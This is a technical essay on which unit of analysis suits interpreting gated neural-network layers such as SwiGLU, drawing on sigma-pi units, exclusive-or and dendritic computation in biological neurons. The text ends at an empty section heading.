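# Multiplicative gating and the unit of analysis for interpreting neural networks

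## Gated layers and the question of the unit

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. Every such explanation uses a unit of analysis, a part of the network to which the researcher assigns a meaning and a causal role. For example, a researcher might claim that one part responds to the colour blue and makes blue-related words more likely. The quality of that claim depends on the choice of part. The neuron, one number in a network's hidden layer, has always been the obvious candidate. But most current language models use gated layers, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input instead of passing one sum through a curve, and a product can behave very differently from a single sum. The right unit may still be the neuron, or it may be a piece of the neuron or some combination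 of many neurons.

### From the residual stream to a gated neuron

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one step as

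new stream = old stream + attention output + feed-forward output,

so that the vector at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Attention moves information between token positions. The feed-forward layer then works on each position separately, with no access to the neighbouring tokens beyond what attention has already brought in.

Each neuron in an ordinary feed-forward layer has one input vector *w* and one output vector *d*, called its down vector. The neuron's activation is *f*(*w·x*), where *x* is the rescaled residual stream, *w·x* is a weighted sum of the entries of *x*, and *f* is a fixed function. A common choice for *f* is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The layer multiplies each neuron's down vector by its activation and adds the results over all neurons to get its output.

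A gated neuron has two vectors on the input side, a gate vector *g* and an up vector *u*, as well as its down vector. In the commonest version, SwiGLU, the activation is

*a* = Swish(*g·x*) × (*u·x*),

and the neuron adds *a* times *d* to the residual stream. Swish(*z*) is *z* times the logistic sigmoid of *z*, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. For large positive *z* it nearly equals *z* (Swish(5) is about 4.97), for large negative *z* it nearly vanishes, and in between it dips slightly below zero, to about −0.28. The activation is the finished product *a*, not either of the two sums that go into it. Because *u·x* can have either sign, so can *a*, and a gated neuron can therefore subtract its down vector as well as add it.

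### Where gating came from

Recurrent networks of the 1990s used gates to control what a memory cell kept. *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (Dauphin, Fan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the version discussed here, the gated linear unit, or GLU. The paper's language model is built from convolutions (layers that slide one set of weights along the text) and multiplies each linear sum by the sigmoid of another. Since a sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, this gate can shrink the linear sum but cannot amplify it or reverse its sign.

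They chose the gated linear unit to make training easier. A training signal that travels backward through many layers shrinks wherever it passes through a flat part of a curve. The older style of gating multiplies a tanh curve by a sigmoid, and both terms of its gradient carry such a shrinking factor. The gated linear unit has one path through the linear sum, and the signal passes along it without that loss where the gate is open. In their comparison, the networks with gated linear units learned faster and ended with better predictions.

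*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) applied gating to the transformer's feed-forward layer and tested several activation functions for the gate. A gated layer needs three weight matrices where an ordinary one needs two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the parameter count equal. The models learned to fill in missing stretches of text. The table gives their log-perplexity on held-out text, which is lower when a model predicts better.

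| Layer | What one neuron computes | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, *w·x*) | 1.677 |
| GELU | GELU(*w·x*) | 1.679 |
| Swish | Swish(*w·x*) | 1.683 |
| GLU | sigmoid(*g·x*) × (*u·x*) | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | (*g·x*) × (*u·x*) | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | max(0, *g·x*) × (*u·x*) | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | Swish(*g·x*) × (*u·x*) | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | GELU(*g·x*) × (*u·x*) | 1.633 |

GELU is a smooth curve much like Swish. Repeated shorter runs of the same design had standard deviations of 0.010 or less, so GEGLU and SwiGLU are effectively tied, while the gap between them and the ordinary layers is several times larger than the noise. Removing the product from SwiGLU worsens the score by 0.047, whereas removing only the curve, as in the bilinear row, worsens it by 0.012. On these numbers, most of the benefit comes from the multiplication.

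Shazeer did not explain the improvement, crediting it to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. Gating was adopted because it made training easier and predictions better. Neither founding paper addresses how the product affects the meaning of a neuron, so interpretability researchers had to take up the question later.

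Work on interpreting language models can hardly avoid gated layers, because the design is now close to standard. According to *Prox* (2026), gated units have largely displaced ReLU and GELU layers, with SwiGLU the most widely adopted. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists SwiGLU for six models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and describes the same basic architecture for its two mixture-of-experts models, which split the feed-forward layer into many parallel blocks. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) reports on open models of 0.9 to 375 billion parameters that keep SwiGLU as an established component but change parts of the attention mechanism. Google's Gemma uses the GELU version of the gate instead, according to a comparison of reference code in Türkoğlu's *The novelty exposed* (2026). The standard design could still change. *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026)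 reports that a partly gated layer beat SwiGLU in all eleven configurations of one test series, lowering perplexity by 0.3 to 1.65 percent, but the largest of those models had about one billion parameters.

### Why researchers look past the neuron at all

The case for treating a neuron as a unit starts from the idea of a privileged basis, a coordinate system that the architecture singles out. The residual stream has no privileged basis. If one rotated the whole space, and rotated the weights that read from it and write to it to match, the model would compute the same thing (leaving aside details of the rescaling step), so the architecture gives no reason to expect any single coordinate to be meaningful. The hidden part of a feed-forward layer does have a privileged basis, because the activation function acts on each coordinate separately and a rotation would mix the coordinates before the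 function was applied. A gated layer also multiplies its two sums coordinate by coordinate. These operations make it possible, but not certain, that individual neurons carry individual meanings.

The evidence from inspecting neurons is mixed. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to people. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping, nearly perpendicular directions. If there are more directions than neurons, each neuron must contribute to several of them. Barez and colleagues stress that this is a hypothesis, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every concept. Polysemantic neurons alone are therefore weak evidence for superposition.

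If meanings lie along directions rather than axes, researchers need a way to find those directions. For several years their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of entries from a large learned dictionary. It is trained to reconstruct the vector accurately while keeping few entries active. A transcoder applies the same method to a computation. It is a wider, sparser substitute for a feed-forward layer, trained to predict the layer's output from its input. An entry in either kind of dictionary is called a learned feature.

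The dictionaries are large and approximate. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 239,616 neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The sparse autoencoders in the same experiments, one for each of 26 layers, have 425,984 learned features in total, of which roughly a hundred are active at a time in any one layer. Whatever a dictionary fails to reconstruct becomes an error term, which nobody has labelled and which must be added back into the calculation for the model to behave as before.

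### Four tests for a unit

When people argue about the right unit, they often conflate four tests they might want it to pass: range, intervention, economy and independence.

A unit passes the range test if one description fits it at every level of activity. Researchers commonly label a unit by what its most activating inputs have in common. This method reveals little about weak activations and, for a gated neuron, may reveal nothing about negative ones. Learned features can also fail the test. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S that is inactive on "short" because a more specific feature for that word has taken over part of its direction. Someone who trusted the label would conclude that the model had not detected the S.

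A unit can fit its description, activating in the right places, and still have no effect downstream. In the intervention test, the researcher silences the unit or increases its activation, then checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the description predicts. Other behaviours should stay the same. If silencing the "blue" unit also damages the model's arithmetic, the unit has another role that its label leaves out.

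Economy is about how many units an explanation needs. A circuit is a small set of units, with their connections, that accounts for a behaviour, and the standard check is to replace everything outside the circuit with its average value and see how much of the behaviour survives. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use sentences such as "The parents…", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". The behaviour is then a number *m*, the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb, and

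faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit intact − *m* with nothing intact) / (*m* of the full model − *m* with nothing intact).

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full gap. If fifty units of one kind achieve this but another kind requires five thousand, the fifty give the shorter explanation. A short explanation can still be a bad one, however. If each unit were a whole layer, the circuit would need very few units, but no useful description would fit any of them.

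The remaining test, independence, is whether the unit belongs to the model or is a by-product of the tool that found it. Barez and colleagues report that training the same sparse autoencoder twice on the same activations, with only the random starting point changed, often reproduces fewer than half of the features. Common and clear-cut features are more stable than rare ones. A neuron's three vectors, in contrast, are part of the model's weights, so everyone who inspects the model finds the same ones. Whether retraining the model itself would produce similar neurons is a separate question. Any description of a neuron still depends on the texts and scoring method used to write it.

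These tests overlap with a broader scheme in the same survey, which grades interpretability methods on attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Completeness has different meanings across papers. For Barez and colleagues, high completeness is good because it means the identified parts account for most of the behaviour. Arora and colleagues remove the circuit and measure what is left, so their ideal score is zero.

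### Below the neuron, at it, or above it

"Below" and "above" refer here to size, not depth in the network. A unit below the neuron is part of one neuron, and a unit above it draws on several.

A candidate unit smaller than the neuron can be defined by the sign of the activation. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes the two ways a SwiGLU neuron can be strongly active. If the gate sum and the up sum are both large and positive, the neuron adds a large multiple of its down vector to the residual stream. If the gate sum is large and positive but the up sum is large and negative, it subtracts a large multiple of that vector. Because different inputs produce these opposite effects, one could treat the neuron as sign-split, counting its positive and negative activations as two units. Alternatively, one could divide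 the neuron by treating the gate sum and the up sum as separate units, each with its own description.

At the level of the neuron, the candidate unit is the activation *a*, measured after the gate and before the down vectors mix it with other neurons' activations. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by measuring the layer's output, where the activations are already mixed and the coordinates are no longer privileged. In their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness on subject-verb agreement.

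The cleanest candidate for a unit larger than the neuron comes from the bilinear layer, a gated layer with no nonlinearity on the gate. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, choose an output direction, such as the one that raises a classifier's score for the digit 5, and ask what in the input drives it. Each neuron contributes to that direction in some proportion, and the contributions add up to an interaction matrix, a table of weights on all pairs of input entries. The output along the chosen direction depends on the input only through this matrix, so the direction and its matrix together form the unit. Other candidates larger than the neuron are groups of neurons that act together, whole experts in a mixture-of-experts model, and most learned features, since many neurons usually contribute to each one. The interaction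 matrix follows exactly from the weights, with no dictionary to train and no error term, but only when the gate has no nonlinearity, which excludes SwiGLU.

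## Sigma-pi units and other early models that multiply

Networks that multiply their inputs are older than gated layers. The connectionists of the 1970s and 1980s, who modelled thought with networks of simple units, mostly used units that pass a weighted sum of their inputs through a threshold or a smooth function. Some also proposed units that multiply their inputs, and the algebra for those units also describes a gated layer.

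### What a sum cannot do

One reason to multiply signals was to let one control the effect of another. Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, describe a unit that receives the product of two signals. If one signal is 0, the other has no effect, and if it is 1, the other passes through unchanged. Each signal can therefore gate the other, and a signal that varies works like an adjustable weight on the other signal's connection. This allows one part of a network to reprogram another while both are running.

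Another reason was exclusive-or, the task of responding when exactly one of two inputs is on. A unit that responds whenever *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* is greater than a threshold cannot do this with any choice of weights. It must not respond when both inputs are 0, so the threshold cannot be negative. It must respond to either input alone, so *w₁* and *w₂* must each exceed the threshold. But then their sum exceeds it too, and the unit wrongly responds when both inputs are on. Adding a product of the inputs solves the problem, because *x₁* + *x₂* − 2*x₁x₂* equals 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise.

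A network of adding units can also solve exclusive-or if it has a hidden layer. One such network in Rumelhart and McClelland's book learned the task after 558 passes through the four cases. *Multiplicative processing in the modeling of cognitive activities in large neural networks* (Valle-Lisboa, Pomi and Mizraji, 2023), a review of this literature, cites a comparison by Pao in which a network that received products of its inputs needed far fewer training steps than a network with hidden layers. This is expected because, once the product is available as an input, the answer is a weighted sum, and a single layer can learn the weights with a simple rule.

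The same review gives an example closer to language. Early memory models stored associations in a matrix, which turned the vector for an object into the vector for its name. The name should depend on context: "book" in English, "libro" in Spanish. If the context is just a further input to the sum, switching from English to Spanish adds the same vector to the answer whatever the object is, and no single vector turns "book" into "libro" and also "dog" into "perro". Mizraji's solution was to multiply. With *p* for the current context and *f* for the current object, the memory's output is

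Σₖ (*pₖ·p*) × (*fₖ·f*) × *nameₖ*,

where each stored association *k* has its own context *pₖ*, object *fₖ* and name. An association contributes only if both its context and its object match.

This is the formula of a bilinear layer. Each association is one neuron, whose gate vector reads the context, up vector reads the object and down vector writes the name. The neuron works well as a unit of analysis here because one description, such as "the Spanish for book", covers everything it does. This depends on the assumption that the stored contexts are perpendicular to one another and the stored objects are too. If they overlap, as concepts in a language model do under the superposition hypothesis, an input will also partly activate neurons for other associations.

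Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* uses products for a similar purpose but spreads the meaning over many units. To store a variable together with its value (say, that the subject of a sentence is "Ann"), the network activates a collection of units, each of which multiplies one feature of the variable by one feature of the value. When the variable and the value are each spread over several features, the pair is represented only by the pattern across the collection.

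### The sigma-pi unit

The general form of a multiplying unit takes its name from the Greek letters for sum and product. Mel and Koch, in *Sigma-Pi Learning*, write its output as

*y* = *s*(Σⱼ *wⱼcⱼ*),

where each *cⱼ* is a product of some of the inputs, *wⱼ* is the weight on that product, and *s* is an optional threshold or curve. Mel and Koch call each product a cluster. They credit Feldman and Ballard with first proposing units of this kind, in 1982, and adapt their own formula from Rumelhart and McClelland. A cluster can in principle contain any number of inputs, but Rumelhart and McClelland had no application that needed more than two.

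In a chapter of the same book, Ronald Williams points out that calling an input excitatory or inhibitory makes sense only if raising it always moves the output in the same direction, whatever the other inputs are. Exclusive-or breaks this condition, because raising *x₁* raises the output when *x₂* is 0 and lowers it when *x₂* is 1. In a sigma-pi unit, the direction of an input's effect may likewise depend on the other inputs. An input's weights alone therefore don't determine whether it raises or lowers a gated neuron's activation.

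### The cost of having every product

A unit that adds *n* inputs needs *n* weights. To also use any product of two inputs, including squares, it needs *n*(*n*+1)/2 more, and the number of triple products grows roughly as *n*³/6. With 4,096 inputs, there are about 8.4 million pairs and 11.5 billion triples. Williams's general definition has a weight for every subset of the inputs, so the unit can compute any logical function, but it requires over a million weights for only 20 inputs.

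Mel and Koch ran into this problem when they proposed that nerve cells in the cortex are sigma-pi units. Their paper is theoretical and reports no trained network or simulation, so it offers no evidence on how well the scheme learns. Each input responds to a narrow range of one variable, such as the angle of a joint. A cluster multiplies several such inputs, so it responds to one combination of values, like one entry in a lookup table. Learning changes only the cluster weights. With each example, a weight grows in proportion to the product of its cluster's activity and a teaching signal, and shrinks in proportion to its own size, until it settles at a level proportional to the average of that product. The proposal doesn't require exact multiplication, because a local threshold could also make a cluster respond only when all its inputs are active together.

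Three variables with 100 inputs each allow a million possible clusters of three inputs, but Mel and Koch estimated that there was room for only 166,000. That figure is consistent with a group of about 100 nerve cells, which they treated as one large unit. They assumed 5,000 synapses per cell, enough for fewer than 1,700 clusters on each. They therefore supposed that clusters form only when learning requires them, at places where the right fibres happen to run close together.

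Another solution is to let training decide which product a unit computes. Durbin and Rumelhart (1989), in *Product Units*, introduced a unit that raises each input to a learned power and multiplies the results. For example, exponents of 2, 1 and 0 on three inputs give *x₁*²*x₂*, and the zero removes the third input. A sigma-pi unit has a fixed set of products and learns a weight for each, while a product unit needs only one exponent per input and can learn any single term of a polynomial. Ordinary adding units then combine the terms. However, Leerink, Giles and colleagues, in *Learning with Product Units*, had trouble training such networks by backpropagation, the standard method of passing errors backward through the layers. They proposed some unusual heuristics to address this, and used them to solve well-studied problems with significantly fewer neurons than earlier work had reported.

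Gated layers limit multiplication in another way. Each neuron multiplies exactly two quantities, each to the first power, and both are sums over all the inputs with learned weights.

### A gated neuron as a table of pairs

The bilinear neuron, with no curve on its gate, is the easiest case. Multiplying out its two sums gives

(*g·x*)(*u·x*) = (Σᵢ *gᵢxᵢ*)(Σⱼ *uⱼxⱼ*) = Σᵢ Σⱼ *gᵢuⱼxᵢxⱼ*.

Each pair of inputs enters with weight *gᵢuⱼ*, so the neuron is a sigma-pi unit in which every cluster has size two. (Williams's definition uses each input at most once per product, so the squares *xᵢ*² are a small extension.) Take two inputs, a gate vector of (1, 2) and an up vector of (3, −1). The pair weights form this table:

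| | *x₁* (up weight 3) | *x₂* (up weight −1) |
|---|---|---|
| *x₁* (gate weight 1) | 3 | −1 |
| *x₂* (gate weight 2) | 6 | −2 |

The product *x₁x₂* appears twice, so its total weight is 6 − 1 = 5, and the neuron computes 3*x₁*² + 5*x₁x₂* − 2*x₂*². The lower row is twice the upper one. Every row in such a table is a multiple of the up vector, so the table has rank one. A single such neuron can compute exclusive-or. If the gate and up vectors are both (1, −1), the neuron computes (*x₁* − *x₂*)², which is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they agree.

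The rank-one form means the neuron needs few parameters. With 4,096 inputs there are 4,096 × 4,097 / 2 = 8,390,656 distinct products, and 8,192 numbers determine the weights on all of them, about one number for every thousand products. The neuron has slightly fewer than 8,192 degrees of freedom, because doubling the gate vector and halving the up vector leaves those weights unchanged.

With so few numbers, a neuron cannot choose its products one at a time. Rumelhart and McClelland illustrate the sigma-pi unit with one that receives *BC* + *DE*, the sum of two separate products. Two bilinear neurons can compute this sum, but one cannot. The product (*B* + *D*)(*C* + *E*) also contains *BE* and *DC*, and adjusting the weights cannot remove both of these terms while keeping *BC* and *DE*. Similarly, one pair in a trained neuron cannot be edited alone, because changing one gate weight alters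 a whole row of the table, which covers up to 4,096 products.

### Three levels in the same layer

Neuron *k* of a bilinear layer, with down vector *dₖ*, contributes to the output along a direction *v* in proportion to *v·dₖ*. Collecting the contributions by pairs of inputs gives

output along *v* = Σᵢ Σⱼ [ Σₖ (*v·dₖ*) *gₖᵢuₖⱼ* ] *xᵢxⱼ*.

Here *gₖᵢ* and *uₖⱼ* are entries of neuron *k*'s gate and up vectors. The bracket is the interaction matrix that Pearce and colleagues study. The formula is again a sigma-pi unit, with the bracket as the weight on each product. The output direction can have tables that a single neuron can't, because its table is a weighted sum of many rank-one tables. With 4,096 inputs, 4,096 suitable neurons are enough to build any table, for instance by supplying one row each. Breaking the summed table into meaningful parts is a task for tensor analysis.

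Mel and Koch noticed the same property in their own model. If several sigma-pi units add their outputs, the group is itself a sigma-pi unit with a larger set of clusters. This requires the final curve *s* to be nearly straight over a wide range, because a strong curve on each unit would prevent the sums from merging. A bilinear layer has no such curve, so the merger is exact.

The sigma-pi formula fits a bilinear layer equally well whether the unit is a single product, a neuron or an output direction, so any reason to prefer one must come from outside the formula.

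A single product seems an attractive unit of analysis when each input means something by itself, as in Mel and Koch's model or a network that reads pixels. In a transformer, the inputs are entries of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. Rotating the basis would turn every product *xᵢxⱼ* into a mixture of other products but leave the neuron's activation unchanged. A product of two raw stream entries therefore fails the independence test, although a product of two meaningful directions in the stream might pass it.

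Parameter count doesn't always favour the neuron over the output direction, or the reverse. A layer with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and 10,000 neurons would need about 34 billion numbers if every output had its own unrestricted table of pair weights. It actually has about 123 million, because all the outputs draw on the same 10,000 products of sums. The neurons therefore give a more compact description of the whole layer, but someone interested in one output, such as the score for a particular digit, needs only one table and may prefer to ignore how the neurons divide it up.

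SwiGLU changes this picture in one respect. Since Swish(*z*) is *z* times the sigmoid of *z*, the activation is

*a* = sigmoid(*g·x*) × Σᵢ Σⱼ *gᵢuⱼxᵢxⱼ*.

Each neuron keeps its rank-one table, but a factor between 0 and 1, specific to that neuron, now scales the whole table by an amount that depends on the input. For any one input, the scaled tables still add up to an interaction matrix for the chosen output direction. This matrix changes as the factors change, so no single table describes the output direction for all inputs. Each neuron's table stays the same for all inputs, apart from its scale.

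## Multiplication and subunits in dendrites

Mel and Koch supposed that neighbouring synapses on a nerve cell form clusters, and that each cluster computes a result before the cell adds the results together. Physiologists have tested such ideas in living tissue and in detailed computer models. If parts of a nerve cell can compute on their own, a description of the brain could start from either those parts or the whole cell. Interpreting a gated neuron involves much the same choice.

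### How a branch can act before the cell body

A nerve cell receives most of its inputs on its dendrites, thin branching extensions of the cell body. Each input arrives at a synapse, where it opens channels that let current flow through the membrane. Excitatory synapses raise the local voltage, while inhibitory ones lower it or hold it down. These voltage changes shrink as they spread along the dendrite towards the cell body. If the voltage there crosses a threshold, the cell fires a spike, a pulse that it sends to other cells.

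If voltages simply added, the cell would be a weighted-sum unit with a threshold. *Contribution of sublinear and supralinear dendritic integration to neuronal computations* (Tran-Van-Minh, Cazé and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual test for this. The experimenter activates several synapses one at a time, adds the responses, and compares the total with the response to activating them all together. Summation is linear if the two match, supralinear if the joint response is larger, and sublinear if it is smaller.

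Sublinear summation needs no special mechanism, because the current through an excitatory synapse weakens as the local voltage rises. An active synapse therefore reduces the current that a neighbouring synapse can add. Supralinear summation usually depends on voltage-sensitive channels such as the NMDA receptor, which passes much current only if the chemical signal has arrived and the voltage is already raised. Two neighbouring inputs can therefore open channels that neither would open alone, and they sometimes trigger a spike inside the dendrite.

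These interactions can stay local because voltage changes fade with distance. In some cells of the cerebellum, brief signals fade substantially over about 50 micrometres, half the length of the dendrite. A stretch of dendrite can then work as a subunit, applying a nonlinear operation to its own inputs before the cell body adds the results from different subunits.

Tran-Van-Minh and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a cell that should respond to a red apple or a yellow banana, but not to a yellow apple or a red banana. No weighted sum can do this, because the two correct pairs together use the same four inputs as the two wrong pairs. Their weights therefore have the same total, but that total would have to be above twice the threshold for the correct pairs and below it for the wrong ones. Supralinear branches solve the problem if "red" and "apple" arrive on one branch and "yellow" and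 "banana" on another. In this example, the branches are also better units of analysis than the cell, because each branch can be described by one object, while the cell responds to two unrelated objects and so counts as polysemantic.

### Two layers inside one cell

Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, looked for such subunits in a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, the main cell type of the mammalian forebrain. The model cell came from CA1, a region of the hippocampus. They activated dozens of synapses at high frequency across its upper dendrites and found that a simple formula predicted how fast the cell fired. In outline, it is

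firing rate = *G*(Σ_b *s*(*input to branch b*)),

where *s* is an S-shaped curve, *G* is the final threshold, and the sum runs over the cell's several dozen long, thin end branches. This is the formula of an ordinary neural network with one hidden layer, in which each branch takes the place of a hidden neuron. Poirazi and colleagues limited the conclusion to cases where a cell's average firing rate carries its message.

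The formula predicts that two inputs should interact if they arrive on the same branch and simply add up if they arrive on different ones. A cell that sums everything and applies one curve at the end would combine the inputs the same way in both cases. In 2004, physiologists tested this in slices of rat cortex. They placed two fine electrodes beside chosen dendrites of a pyramidal cell, activated each site alone and then both together, and recorded the voltage at the cell body.

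Weak inputs 20 to 40 micrometres apart on the same branch added up linearly. Once the joint response reached about 3.3 millivolts, it was on average more than twice the sum of the separate responses, and with still stronger stimulation it fell slightly below the sum. Inputs on different branches added up almost linearly over most of the range. The supralinear summation occurred only when the two inputs arrived within about 40 milliseconds of each other. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors abolished it in seven of ten cells and reduced it by about 80 percent in the other three.

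These results rule out a single final curve under the conditions of the experiment, but they don't quite establish the branch as the unit. Two sites interacted strongly only when they were less than 40 micrometres apart, and beyond about 80 micrometres inputs on the same branch added up almost linearly. The subunit was more like a sliding window with soft edges. A branch is visible under a microscope, but the position and size of such a window depend partly on which inputs are active and how strong they are, which counts against the subunit on the independence test. The experiment also activated only one or two branches at a time, too weakly to make the cell fire.

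### Exclusive-or in human nerve cells

The response curves in the two-layer model never fall as their input rises. To compute exclusive-or, a cell must respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both together. With excitatory inputs, this is possible only if some part of the cell responds less to strong input than to moderate input. In 2015, Tran-Van-Minh and colleagues wrote that no experiment had described such a response.

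Gidon (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, recorded from human brain tissue kept alive outside the body. Some dendrites produced calcium spikes that were largest when the stimulus just reached threshold and smaller when it was stronger. If each of two inputs is strong enough to reach the threshold alone, the two together overshoot it and the spike shrinks. The paper demonstrated exclusive-or, a response to either input alone but not to both, in a computer model fitted to these recordings rather than in the dendrites themselves.

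That model left open whether the effect would occur with the irregular input of a working brain. *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* (Li, Sun and Zang, 2026) tested this in simulations of human cortical cells with two groups of excitatory synapses. In these simulations, the strength of the calcium current halves for roughly every 8 millivolts by which the dendrite's voltage exceeds the threshold when the spike begins. In one simulation, each group had 15 synapses, each receiving its own random train of signals averaging 20 per second. Either group alone produced dendritic spikes, but both together held the voltage on a high plateau, where the calcium current was too weak to produce separate spikes.

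Exclusive-or depended on the timing of the input. When every synapse was active at the same instant, the voltage rose and fell too quickly to form a plateau, and exclusive-or failed. With irregular input, Li and colleagues tested three synapse arrangements 20 times at each of two input rates, and the full pattern appeared in at least 18 of the 20 runs in every case. It made little difference whether the synapses were close together or spread over several branches. Input rate and synapse number could substitute for each other. In one arrangement, the cell kept firing with 140 synapses at 10 signals per second, but the same number at 40 per second silenced it.

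In these simulations, the plateau also spread to the cell body and held its voltage too high for it to fire. A dendrite in this state can silence the whole cell, which doesn't fit the picture of a branch that computes on its own and then contributes one term to a sum. Exclusive-or shows that a nerve cell can do more than a threshold unit, but it doesn't show that the branch is the right unit of analysis. Li and colleagues say that the complete effect still needs direct confirmation in living cells. Matthew Larkum, who worked on the original recordings, said in a news report republished by ECN Berlin, a neuroscience centre, that researchers lack information on how these dendrites operate when the whole brain is active.

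### How large a network imitates one cell

Another measure of a cell's complexity is the size of the artificial network needed to reproduce its behaviour. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to imitate a detailed model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex. Given the same patterns of synaptic activity over space and time as the cell model, a network needed seven layers to imitate it accurately. ELSC, the brain research centre at the Hebrew University, summarised the later published version in *Paper of the Month September 2021* (2021), which gives a range of five to eight layers. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the cell model and trained again, one hidden layer was enough.

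According to ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, imitating one cortical cell required about 600 to 900 artificial neurons. That figure depends on the type of network and the accuracy demanded, so it isn't a count of parts within the cell. The comparison with and without NMDA receptors is more informative because it changes one component and keeps the method the same. It confirms that these receptors make the cell's behaviour much harder to imitate, but not that the behaviour divides neatly among the branches. The article also leaves open which of these capabilities the brain uses.

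Results like these show that a cell's interior is complicated, but the cell can still be the right unit of analysis. In *Cellular computation and cognition*, Fitch (2023) compares the processing capacity of one nerve cell to that of an entire neural network from the 1990s. He concludes that neuroscience should pay more attention to individual cells because each is a powerful computer in its own right.

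### A multiplication in the fly's visual system

The closest biological analogue of a gated neuron may be the T4 cell, a small neuron in the fruit fly. Groschner, Malis and colleagues (2022) studied these cells in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron*. Each T4 cell responds to bright edges moving in one of four directions. A single light receptor can't detect direction, because it registers the same change in brightness whichever way the edge travels. A motion detector must combine signals from neighbouring points in a way that depends on their order. In one classic model, the detector delays the first signal and multiplies it by the second, so it responds only when the two coincide.

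A T4 cell does something similar with inputs at different positions along its dendrite. When a bright edge moves in the cell's preferred direction, the following events occur in order.

1. In the dark, an input cell called Mi9 keeps releasing glutamate onto the T4 cell. Glutamate excites many nerve cells, but here it opens chloride channels and inhibits. The open channels act as a leak, so an excitatory current has little effect on the voltage.
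2. The edge reaches Mi9's part of the visual field and Mi9 falls silent. The chloride channels close, and the leak shrinks.
3. The edge reaches the next point, where the input cells Mi1 and Tm3 respond to the light and excite the T4 cell. With the leak reduced, their current produces a larger voltage.
4. Two further types of input cell, Mi4 and C3, inhibit the T4 cell a little later.

An edge moving the opposite way brings the inputs in a different order, and the excitation misses the interval in which inhibition is lowest.

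Groschner and colleagues model the T4 cell's voltage as a weighted average. Each type of open channel pulls the voltage towards its own target, with a weight equal to its conductance, which measures how easily current passes. They measured targets of −71 millivolts for the glutamate channels and −21 for the excitatory ones. For a simple example, ignore Mi4 and C3 and suppose that the membrane's own leak also pulls towards −71. If *e* and *i* are the excitatory and inhibitory conductances as multiples of that leak, the voltage rises above −71 by

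50*e* / (1 + *e* + *i*) millivolts.

With invented values of 2 for the inhibition and 1 for the excitation, the formula gives these results:

| | Mi9 active (*i* = 2) | Mi9 silent (*i* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| No excitation (*e* = 0) | 0 mV | 0 mV |
| Excitation (*e* = 1) | 12.5 mV | 25 mV |

Silencing Mi9 alone has no effect on the voltage, and excitation alone raises it by 12.5 millivolts. Together they raise it by 25 millivolts, twice the sum of their separate effects. Two excitatory inputs together produce less than the sum of their separate effects, since doubling *e* while Mi9 is active gives 20 millivolts instead of 25. The operation only resembles multiplication, because with a true product excitation would have no effect until Mi9 fell silent, and doubling the excitation would always double the response.

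The recordings support this account. As a bright edge moved in the preferred direction, the T4 cell's electrical resistance increased to about 147 percent of its starting value just before the voltage rose. No other combination of edge and direction produced such a peak. When Groschner and colleagues silenced the gene for the chloride channel in T4 cells, the resistance was high from the start and the cells became less selective. Their response to edges 60 degrees away from the preferred direction was about 90 percent of their best response, compared with 73 percent in normal cells.

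Silencing the gene in both T4 cells and the related T5 cells, which respond to dark edges, also changed the flies' behaviour. Flies walking on a ball turned too strongly when bright edges moved past, and they could not keep a dark bar in front of them. Their response to moving dark edges stayed normal, which fits the explanation because T5 cells have no such channels on their dendrites. The release from inhibition does well on the intervention test because removing it changed the predicted responses and left a closely related one intact.

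A model with a single voltage for the whole cell, and no voltage-sensitive channels, reproduced the recorded responses well, so this multiplication doesn't need separate branches. The two factors are types of synapse acting on that shared voltage. Researchers can identify and manipulate each factor, but neither one alone signals the direction of motion, so a description such as "bright edge moving upward" fits only the cell's output.

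### One curve for the whole cell

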